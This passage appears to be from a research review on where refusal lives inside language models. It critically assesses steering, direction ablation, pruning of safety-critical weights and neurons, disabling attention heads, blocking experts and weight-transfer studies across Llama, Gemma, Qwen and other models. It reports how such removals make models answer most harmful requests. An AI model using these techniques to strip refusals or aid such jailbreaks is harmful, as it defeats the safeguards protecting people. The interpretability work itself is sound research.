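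Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A question may be too vague to answer, require abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53° to 66°), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

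These differences almost disappeared when Joad and colleagues added the directions to the stream, which researchers call steering. The test set had 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each group right. Gemma refused at least 92% of the first group and at least 93% of the second, whichever direction was added. Steering pushed the model towards refusing everything and did not help it tell the two groups apart.

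The wording did vary between directions. Directions taken from requests that treat the model as a person produced answers in which the model stressed that it isn't human, while some of the safety directions produced moral objections or professional disclaimers.

Any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so these end points are weak evidence by themselves. The same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal also appeared at weaker settings, which is stronger evidence.

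Removing directions gave different results. In a pooled test, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. In Llama 3, the figures were at most 39% for a single direction and 70% for the mixture. In Qwen, the results for single directions varied more, from 1% to 74%, and the figure for the mixture was 87%.

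A component shared by all 11 directions would explain why the mixture does better. Suppose each direction is an equal blend of a shared core and a separate part, with the separate parts at right angles to the core and to each other. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues measured. Removing a single direction would leave 71% of the core's length. Removing the average of all 11 would leave only 29%, because averaging shrinks the separate parts relative to the core.

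Their analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this account. A small set of features was common to all kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others belonged to particular topics or styles. The results of another test fit less well. Removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. This effect is far stronger than in the pooled test, where the same direction reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals.

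*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partial overlap, in Qwen3 4B, between the directions for declining because a question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge, and because the request is unsafe. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to decline for lack of knowledge but barely affected its safety refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations behind over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, vary along more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful requests.

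Some components may govern only how a model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing one component at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B reduced formal refusals from 100% to 75% of its responses to harmful requests. Another 15% of responses were deflections, such as a change of subject, and 10% were neither. The features at that layer correspond to apologies and safety warnings, which suggests that a late step puts the refusal into words.

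### Redundant features

If a model has backups for refusal, removing the active parts should activate others, as happens with the backup attention heads described earlier. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found such backup features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from sparse-autoencoder features nearly aligned with the refusal direction, then narrowed them to smaller sets whose removal still made the models answer. With these sets removed, Llama answered 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma 33%. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

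Most features in these sets were inactive to begin with (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma), yet removing them still had an effect. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of requests answered fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The most likely explanation is that removing the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then keep the model refusing.

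This is good evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show that the model has spare detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features switched on at special tokens after the removal, and about 97% of those switched on at the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so activity there can't depend on what the user asked and must be caused by the removal itself. These features could still influence refusal indirectly, because later tokens can attend to the marker.

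When Prakash and colleagues set redundant features to high values in Gemma, the model called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it. The same intervention in Llama produced little more than a few stray uses of "no". The features found also depend on the autoencoder used. Earlier work cited by Prakash and colleagues found only about 30% overlap between the features of autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points.

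### One signal or a copy in every layer

Refusal could also be redundant across layers, with each layer producing its own refusal signal. In July 2026, a small replication of the original experiment tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher computed a mean-difference direction for each of the 32 layers and removed each one only from its own layer. The model then answered 97% of 100 harmful requests, the same share as when the researcher removed layer 12's direction from every layer. Layer 12 had been the most effective single layer, but the model still answered 98% when the researcher left that layer alone and removed the other 31 directions. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

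The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The test covers one model and skips only one layer, and the gap between 97% and 98% is a single request. All three figures are so close to 100% that a moderate difference could not have shown up in them. The versions did differ on a finer score, where lower values mean less inclination to refuse. It was −3.67 with layer 12's direction removed everywhere and about −1 in both layer-by-layer versions.

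The scoring was also crude. It counted any answer containing a refusal phrase as a refusal, and the few remaining "refusals" were compliant answers that contained a word such as "cannot". Phrase matching can also miss refusals that are worded unusually. The replication did not measure whether the model kept its general abilities.

A deeper problem with the design is that one signal passing through the network would give the same result as independent copies. The residual stream is a running sum, so a signal that layer 10 writes is still there at layers 11, 12 and 13. If the researcher leaves layer 12 alone, whatever that layer adds survives only until the removal at layer 13 deletes it, provided the two layers' directions are similar.

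Directions do drift over longer stretches of layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which tracked concepts in general, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 (an angle of about 73°) between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it takes shape. But a single signal can change direction as it moves up the network, so this drift doesn't imply several separate signals.

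The replication's first result counts against fully independent copies. With layer 12's direction removed, the model answered 97% of the requests. If every layer held a copy sufficient to cause refusal, each in a different direction, the other copies would have remained intact and the model would have kept refusing. Removing one direction would remove all the copies that shared it, but in a running sum such copies are contributions to one signal.

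Two earlier findings are also consistent with a single signal that builds up across layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several mean-difference directions taken from different layers worked no better than removing one. Removing four or more of their independent directions did work better, so there seems to have been room for improvement. Prakash and colleagues found that the vectors for harmful requests become steadily more similar to the refusal direction from layer to layer, up to the layer where they measured that direction.

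A better test would be to remove the refusal direction from only one block of layers and check whether later layers write it back. If they did so without relying on the signal the block had carried, the case for copies would be much stronger.

### Refusal in models that reason first

In ordinary chat models, the decision to refuse has to form by the first word of the answer. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and the decision can form anywhere in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Removing a refusal direction made all four answer harmful requests more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, which suggests the direction is harder to separate from general ability.

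The chain of thought affects the outcome. For each of 1,946 requests, Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers to the same request did overall. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was complete.

When the outcome of a request depended heavily on the chain, the chain's first sentence often settled it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

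Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in the same DeepSeek model, using 100 harmful requests that it refused without steering. In one condition, they let the model write its chain of thought without steering and kept that text fixed. They then steered the model away from refusal, using a direction computed at the last of the tokens that end the instruction, and had it regenerate only the final answer. At the most effective layer, this reversed 39% of the refusals, which is their best-known figure. In the other conditions, they changed where they computed the direction or what they did with the chain of thought.

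| Steering direction computed at | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| End of thinking | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

The 39% is therefore poor evidence that a single direction has little control over refusal in this model. The same kind of steering reached 94% when the model regenerated its chain of thought. The figure was low because the original chain, written before the steering, often contains reasons to refuse, and these remain in the context when the model generates its answer. Removing the chain raised the figure to 70%.

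The experiment covers only one model. Yang and colleagues steered one layer at a time, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those for removal at every layer. The model is also an unusual test of safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that its developer trained it to imitate a larger model's outputs and documents no separate safety training, so it may have learned to refuse by imitation.

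The last row of the table is the hardest to explain in terms of particular layers or directions. The unsteered model still answered 48% of the requests when given a chain of thought from a steered run, although its weights were unchanged and only the text carried over.

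## Removing parts: weights, neurons, attention heads and experts

Removing one direction from every layer showed that refusal depends on few dimensions, but it did not show which parts of the network produce refusal. Other researchers have removed single weights, rows of weight matrices, attention heads, or the "experts" that replace the MLP in some models. They have repeatedly found small sets of these parts whose removal stops many refusals, often with little damage to general ability. However, the sets differ in size and position, even across three studies of the same model, Llama 2 7B.

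### Subtracting what the model needs for everything else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) established the approach that later studies followed. They searched the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 for weights that refusal depends on but ordinary tasks don't. They excluded the shared weights because refusing also takes ordinary language skills, so deleting every weight it depends on would stop refusals by breaking the model.

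They borrowed an importance score from research on pruning, the practice of shrinking networks by deleting weights. For a prompt paired with a response, the loss is L = −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model finds the response probable. Each weight w gets the score

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

over a sample of such pairs. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01.

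Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals (the safety score) and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers (the utility score). In each row of each weight matrix, they selected the weights with the highest safety scores and excluded any that also had high utility scores. They call the remaining weights "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single weight.

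Suppose a row has ten weights with these scores:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility score | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four most important weights for safety are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four most important for utility are 1, 2, 5 and 6. Removing the utility weights from the safety set leaves weights 3 and 4, and only these are set to zero. Weights 1 and 2 are left unchanged even though they matter most for refusal. A safety region found this way contains only the weights that are important for refusal but not for other tasks, and these may be only a small part of what produces a refusal.

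The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7B model, the model stopped refusing but also lost its general ability. Its average accuracy on six language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. The model still counted as answering harmful requests because the scoring treated any output without a refusal phrase as an answer, including nonsense.

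The damage was much more selective with the subtraction. The table gives some of the results for the 7B model, which answered almost no plain harmful requests before the removal. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker has optimised to stop a model refusing.

| Share of weights removed | Plain harmful requests answered | Requests with an adversarial suffix answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
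| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate close to 1, with accuracy above 0.5, after removing less than 3% of the weights. For plain requests, the rate they describe as "close to 1" ranges from 70 to 92% in this model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.375, so the fall from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. In a model this size, 3% of the weights is still about 200 million.

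Removing less than 1%, by contrast, left most ordinary refusals intact but made them much easier to overturn with adversarial suffixes. This is clearest in the 13B model, which answered none of the requests with adversarial suffixes before the removal and 82 to 92% of them afterwards. After the removal, it answered only 13 to 30% of requests without a suffix.

### The rank-level version

Wei and colleagues also removed directions from weight matrices instead of single weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices that each write along only one output direction, and they call these components "ranks". They recorded each matrix's outputs while the model processed refusals and used singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, to find the directions that carried most of the output. They did the same for ordinary answers. If Πˢ keeps only the part of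 a vector that lies along the main safety directions, and Πᵘ does the same for the main utility directions, the component they removed from a weight matrix W is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the identity matrix. This takes the safety part of the output, sets aside whatever lies along the utility directions, and deletes the rest. If the main utility direction is (1, 0) and the main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), an output of (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction. The removal turns it into (3, 0), keeping the part that utility also uses.

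Removing only 6 of the 4,096 dimensions of each matrix made the 7B model answer 71% of plain harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Because accuracy hardly changed, this is better evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability than the single-weight results are. Without the step that protects general ability, deleting just the top safety direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 0.38, about the level of guessing. The separation was less clear in the 13B model. Several versions of the removal that kept accuracy at 0.60 to 0.62 made it answer only 30 to 41% of plain requests, and a version that reached 91% cut accuracy to 0.52.

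### Sparse but spread out

These results show that a small share of the weights can matter a great deal for refusal, but not that those weights are grouped in one part of the model. Wei and colleagues picked the same share of top-scoring weights from every row of every matrix, so before the subtraction their selection covered all layers evenly. Even if safety were concentrated in layers 6 to 14, for example, this method could not have found that.

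Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between safety and utility weights using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the ten-weight example it is 2/6, or 0.33. They took the top 5% of weights for each purpose in the 7B model and found less overlap in the MLP parts than in the attention parts. A similar comparison of output directions gave the same result. They concluded that safety and utility are more separate in the MLPs. This also means that the subtraction removes more of the attention weights, so the final region leans towards the MLPs.

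A comparison method looked for the important parts by training a probe on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads. About half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. But removing the 10 to 300 heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less, at any given level of model accuracy, than removing the weights found by subtraction.

Probing could hardly have worked here, because so many heads got excellent scores. The instructions came from AdvBench and a cleaned version of Alpaca. Lee and colleagues could tell these collections apart by vocabulary, so a head that carries only topic information would pass the test.

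### Rows and columns in the early layers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, removed larger units and found a smaller region. Their "neuron" is a whole row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the MLP part. They rated a neuron's importance for a request x by how much the layer's output h(x) changes without it:

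‖h without the neuron(x) − h(x)‖

A neuron counted as a safety neuron if this change exceeded a threshold for every harmful request in a set. The table shows the effect of setting about 0.5% of neurons to zero. Capability is the average of the scores on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: before | After removing safety neurons | After removing random neurons | Capability before and after removing safety neurons |
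|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 87% | 6% | 36.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 83% | 22% | 70.6 → 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 87% | 39% | 51.4 → 50.3 |

The random control shows that not every loss of this size stops refusals. The small fall in capability is more surprising, because Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using only harmful requests. A neuron that is important for every harmful request could easily be important for every other request too, and when Wei and colleagues skipped their subtraction, the model broke down. The two findings are hard to reconcile. The different units and scores may explain the discrepancy, but neither group tested this. Zhao and colleagues do recognise that some safety neurons also support general ability, since one of their training methods excludes the shared neurons.

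Refusal held up at first as neurons were removed, then collapsed once the share removed reached about 0.1% in Mistral, 0.15% in Llama 3 and 0.3% in Llama 2. This pattern would occur if many neurons contributed to a sum that has to pass a threshold, or if some neurons could compensate for the loss of others.

The layer the neurons were in mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues removed safety neurons from the bottom layer upwards, refusal had almost completely broken down after 10 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and after 16 in Llama 3. When they started from the top layer, refusal broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were gone. They concluded that the first several layers handle safety together.

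A safer, narrower conclusion is that refusal can survive the loss of the late safety neurons but not of the early ones. This would be expected if early layers supply information that later layers turn into a refusal, so it doesn't conflict with the patching experiments in which refusal returned only about halfway up the network. The number of safety neurons in each layer also matters, because if most of them are in the lower layers, starting from the bottom removes more of them sooner.

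Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30% of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons in another. They took this to be one reason why safety training in one language protects poorly in others. The low overlap is compatible with a refusal direction shared across languages, because different neurons can write along the same direction. It is also weak evidence of a difference between languages unless two separate sets of English requests would give a much higher overlap. Li, Su and colleagues have since tested whether safety regions stay the same when the harmful requests change.

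Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that interfering with one MLP neuron can stop refusals in seven models from two families.

### Attention heads, and two ways to disable one

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied only attention heads in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. For each harmful request, they scored every head by how much disabling it changed the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B, averaged over three test sets. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

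Choosing a new head for every request doesn't show that any one head matters in general, so Zhou and colleagues also looked for heads that matter across a set of requests. They measured how far disabling a head rotated the main directions in the model's top-layer vectors, then built groups by adding the most influential head at each step. Disabling one group of three heads in Llama 2 7B led the model to answer 72% of harmful requests. Most of the 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when disabled alone. Removing larger groups made the model produce more nonsense. Zhou and colleagues counted nonsense as a failure to answer, which is a stricter rule than Wei and colleagues used.

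The effect depended heavily on the method used to disable a head. The first method made the head spread its attention evenly, so that at the tenth token of a prompt it gave each of the first ten tokens a weight of 0.1. The second left the attention pattern alone and shrank the head's output almost to nothing. With heads chosen for a whole test set, the first method added an average of 63 to 68 percentage points to the share of harmful requests the model answered, while the second added at most 2. The two methods also selected almost entirely different heads.

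Zhou and colleagues think the important heads pick out harmful features from a request, and that making a head's attention even across tokens prevents this. They suggest that shrinking a head's output has less effect because other parts of the model compensate. However, if a head passes on evidence of harm, removing its whole output should also remove that evidence. A head with even attention still writes an average over all the earlier tokens to the residual stream, and later layers may never have received such an average from that head in training. Some of the lost refusals could therefore come from a misleading signal that the ablation adds. Disabling the same heads in both ways and comparing the results would help to separate the two explanations.

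In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the aligned model with those of its base model, and the hybrid stayed nearly as safe as the original. Refusal therefore mostly didn't depend on the changes that safety training made to attention, even though disabling a few heads stopped it. The important heads also overlapped substantially between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, which share a base model. Like the harm detector in the made-up network described earlier, these heads seem to be necessary for refusal but not created by safety training.

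*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also locates safety in a small subset of heads, which it finds using the refusal direction. No single head was necessary in the small Qwen model mentioned earlier, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has parts that are easier to count and switch off. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, in place of a single large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and uses 8 per layer for any one token.

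*SAFEx* (2025) looks for safety experts by counting how often the router chooses each one. The researchers ran harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests and harmless requests through four models. To reduce the influence of any one sample, they drew several samples of requests and kept only the experts that were among the most used in every sample. They assumed that experts used heavily for both the original harmful requests and the jailbreak versions detect harmful content. The models mostly refused the original requests, so the researchers assumed that experts used heavily only for those requests control refusal. They then blocked the router from choosing these refusal experts.

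| Model | Experts blocked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate on jailbreak requests, nothing blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

A fall of about 20 points is large for so few blocked experts, and *SAFEx* concludes that safety in these models relies heavily on a small subset of experts. But Qwen3 kept about three quarters of its refusals, so most of them didn't depend on the 12 experts. The intervention was also larger than the fraction 12 in 6,144 suggests, because the researchers chose these experts for being among the busiest. Blocking equally busy experts with no suspected link to safety would show how much of the fall comes from general disruption. The nearest thing to this control used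 15 Qwen3 experts picked by a version of the search without repeated sampling. Blocking them lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points.

Later work casts doubt on using the router's choices as a guide. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) steered Mixtral and two other models. They first computed a mean-difference direction from the whole residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and subtracted it from the stream at one layer. The models then answered at least 65 of 100 harmful requests. Next they computed a separate direction from each expert's output and measured how much of the original effect each one reproduced.

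When Marbut and colleagues could choose the layer and token position freely, the best direction from a single expert reproduced 78% of the effect on average. At the layer and position that had worked best for the full stream, a single expert reproduced only 54%. Some of this difference must come from the wider search, which had more chances to find a strong direction. The expert-level methods also did worse when a system prompt told the model to be safe. With the position fixed, they then reproduced 46% of the full effect on average, compared with 76% without a system prompt. Marbut and colleagues found that the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless requests did not reliably provide effective directions, and concluded that refusal is spread unevenly over the network.

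To get enough data, the steering experiment ran every expert on every token, including tokens the router would never have sent to that expert. All the experts in a layer read the same residual stream, so if the stream already carries a signal of harm, many of them will produce different outputs for harmful and harmless requests. An expert can therefore supply a useful steering direction without contributing much to refusal in normal use. The router may also use an expert often on harmful requests because of their subject matter. Neither steering nor routing frequency shows which experts refusal depends on, and the blocking experiment covers only experts chosen by routing frequency.

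### Why the studies disagree about attention and MLPs

Wei and colleagues found safety easier to isolate in the MLPs than in the attention parts. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2 7B's safety neurons in the attention parts, although these have less than half as many parameters as the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues stopped most refusals by disabling three attention heads. Differences in method can explain much of this disagreement, but differences in training can't, because all three groups tested the same chat model.

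| Study | Unit | What makes a unit important | Effect of the method on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weight | Large estimated effect on refusals, small effect on ordinary answers | Takes equal shares from every matrix, then strikes out more attention weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of a matrix | Changes the layer's output on every harmful request | Strikes out nothing that ordinary tasks share |
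| Zhou and colleagues | Attention head | Changes the output or top-layer vectors when disabled | Cannot find anything in the MLPs |

The results of the first two studies may describe the same arrangement, because Wei and colleagues looked for weights that matter only for safety, while Zhao and colleagues looked for any neurons that matter for it. If attention weights matter for both refusal and ordinary tasks, they would score highly in Zhao's search, which used only harmful requests, and drop out of Wei's, which excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks.

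The 77% figure also depends on how Zhao and colleagues measured importance. To speed up their search, they estimated the importance of MLP neurons from the change in the MLP's output vector, and that of attention neurons from the change in the attention weights. These quantities are on different scales, so the split between attention and MLP depends partly on where the cut-off falls on each. Zhao and colleagues attribute the split to attention handling understanding while MLPs retrieve knowledge, and say that recognising a threat mostly takes understanding. They may be right, but the count alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

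### What a removal can prove

The experiments show that refusal depends on some small sets of parts that general ability can largely do without. The best evidence is the random control in Zhao and colleagues' study and the rank-level results for Llama 2 7B. The experiments don't show that these parts hold the refusal behaviour, or that safety training put it there. The aligned Llama 2 is a counterexample, because it needed a few attention heads to refuse but still refused after its attention weights were replaced with those of its base model.

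The size of a region is also hard to interpret. Each study searched many candidates and reported those whose removal did the most damage, so the result measures the weakest point of whatever produces refusals, not its full extent. A useful comparison would be another narrow behaviour, such as answering French questions in French. If removing 0.5% of a model's neurons could selectively destroy that too, the small size of the safety region would reflect how language models work in general and would be little evidence about safety training.

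Removal experiments can miss parts that have backups, like the redundant features that Prakash and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they overlooked some heads because other parts compensated for their removal. Further training can also create new pathways in a model. Wei and colleagues use this to explain why freezing the weights they identified as safety-critical gave little protection against fine-tuning.

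Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency by training only the safety neurons of three base models on example refusals. The models answered at least 97% of plain harmful requests before this training and at most 6% after it. Changing these few neurons was therefore enough to produce refusals, but this would show that they are special only if training an equally small random set of neurons did not have the same effect.

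## Transferring parts of an aligned model into its base model

Copying part of an aligned model into its base model tests whether that part is sufficient for refusal, whereas removing it from the aligned model tests whether it is necessary.

The result also depends on whether researchers copy activations or weights. Suppose refusal depends on a chain of three parts: a harm detector in layer 10, a relay in layer 15 and a writer in layer 20. Removing any of them stops refusals. Copying only the writer's activation from the aligned model restores refusals, because that activation already reflects the output of the other two parts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a successful copy needs to cover only a cross-section of a mechanism.

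Copying a later part's weights into the base model is a harder test than copying its activations, because the weights have to work with the input from the base model's earlier part. If safety training changed the two parts to work together, copying either one's weights alone may have no effect. Activation transfers therefore tend to overstate the role of late parts, and weight transfers tend to miss parts that work only in combination.

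A copied activation may also be incompatible with the rest of the model that receives it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists this among the limits of patching. By its standard, evidence is strong only if copying the activation restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. No transfer study of refusal described below meets all three conditions for a single small region.

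### Swapping weights in two pairs of models

Zong and colleagues copied selected weight matrices from aligned models into their base models and counted how often the resulting hybrids refused. The base model in their first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model. The aligned model, RealSafe-R1-7B, is that model after safety training on about 15,000 examples, so the comparison isolates safety training well.

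The second pair isolates the effect of safety training less well. Its base model is the pretrained 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, but its aligned model was trained from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The two differ by that instruction training as well as the later safety data, so a swap can transfer the ability to follow instructions along with the tendency to refuse.

The harmful requests came from three public test sets: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The researchers kept up to 30 requests from each set, choosing only those that the aligned model refused and the base model answered. A hybrid's refusal count on each set can therefore range from about 0, like the base model's, to about 30, like the aligned model's. The researchers inspected every answer by hand. The table gives refusals out of 30 for the three sets, in the order above.

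| Weights copied from the aligned model | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

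Transferring the MLP weights produced far more refusals than transferring the attention weights in all six comparisons. The gap was just as clear when Zong and colleagues tested the first pair on 100 more requests chosen in the same way, with the MLP hybrid refusing 61 and the attention hybrid 8. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that safety is easier to isolate in the MLPs. However, the MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as the attention parts in the first pair and about four times as many in the second, so swapping the MLPs replaces much more of the network.

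Attention still matters in combination with the MLPs. On SGXSTest in the second pair, transferring the MLP weights alone produced 4 refusals and transferring the attention weights alone produced none, although the aligned model, which has both, refused all 30 requests. Most of those refusals must depend on the two working together. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues also found many safety-critical weights in attention's value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, and in middle-layer MLPs.

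Transferring the MLP weights also transferred some over-refusal. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless requests that the first aligned model wrongly refused and its base model answered. The MLP hybrid refused 33 of these, and the attention hybrid refused 2. The MLP swap transferred 61% of the aligned model's correct refusals on this test and 33% of its mistaken ones.

### How much layers 8 to 11 contribute

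The paper's subtitle says that "mid-network blocks" encode refusal, but its results give this part of the claim much weaker support. In the second pair, transferring the middle five layers produced no refusals on any of the three test sets. Transferring either half of the network did not restore full refusal in either pair, and the best result was 18 of 30.

Zong and colleagues do not say which layers the "middle five" are. If they are centred, they start at layer 11 or 12 in the first pair and at layer 13 or 14 in the second, counting from 0. The paper singles out layers 8 to 11, which lie 25 to 39% of the way up. The failure of the middle five is therefore not direct evidence against layers 8 to 11, but it does make "mid-network" a misleading name for them.

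The evidence for layers 8 to 11 comes from a separate experiment on MLP weights alone. Zong and colleagues divided the layers into blocks of four and ran a greedy search for each model pair and test set. Starting from the base model, they added whichever block from the aligned model produced the most refusals, and repeated this until they had added every block. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches.

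They never led by more than one refusal. In the first pair, they produced 7, 3 and 10 refusals, while the best other block produced 6, 3 and 9. In the second pair, they produced 2, 0 and 1, while the best other block produced 1, 0 and 0. In one of the six comparisons where they ranked first, all eight blocks produced zero refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other kinds of safe answer.

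It is still unlikely that the same block came first in all six searches by luck. If all the blocks were equally good and chance decided every search, this would happen about once in 25,000 attempts. Layers 8 to 11 probably have an advantage, but a small one. On the 100 extra requests, they produced 13 refusals, and layers 20 to 23 came second with 11. The full set of MLP weights produced 61, so layers 8 to 11 account for roughly 21% of the effect, compared with 14% per block if it were split evenly among the seven.

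### When the parts don't add up

In the second pair, copying each of the eight blocks separately produced totals of 3, 0 and 1 refusals on the three test sets. Copying all eight together produced 21, 4 and 17. The block containing layers 20 to 23 produced no refusals alone, and the search added it last on TwinPrompt and AdvBench. But adding it to the other seven blocks raised refusals from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt and from 12 to 17 on AdvBench.

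This doesn't necessarily mean that the blocks interact in a complicated way. Suppose the base model's log-odds of refusing are −4 and each of eight blocks adds 1. With one block, the log-odds are −3 and the model refuses about 5% of requests. With all eight, they are +4 and it refuses 98%. The blocks' contributions simply add, but counting refusals hides this because each answer is scored only as a refusal or not. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work. Either way, no single block in the second pair comes close to producing refusal on its own.

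Zong and colleagues instead emphasise that adding aligned weights can reduce refusals, which happened in five of the six searches. In the first model pair, transferring six of the seven blocks produced 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, while transferring all seven produced 19. In the second pair, adding the seventh of eight blocks reduced refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. The block that caused the drop differed between searches.

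Such falls could well be real. Zhang and colleagues found that strengthening certain layers in Llama 3.1 reduces refusal, and copying such a layer could do the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently work against a behaviour, so a partial set of components that leaves them out can outperform the complete mechanism.

But most of these falls are small enough to be noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. Zong and colleagues added the seven blocks in three different orders and tested the resulting hybrids on 30 harmless requests. The three hybrids with all seven blocks are identical, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 requests. Only the falls from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4 are larger than this difference of 3.

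The search also makes a late fall more likely. At each step it keeps the best of several hybrids, which favours those that scored well by luck. At the last step there is only one hybrid left to test, so this advantage disappears. On the larger set of 100 requests, the final fall was only from 64 to 61.

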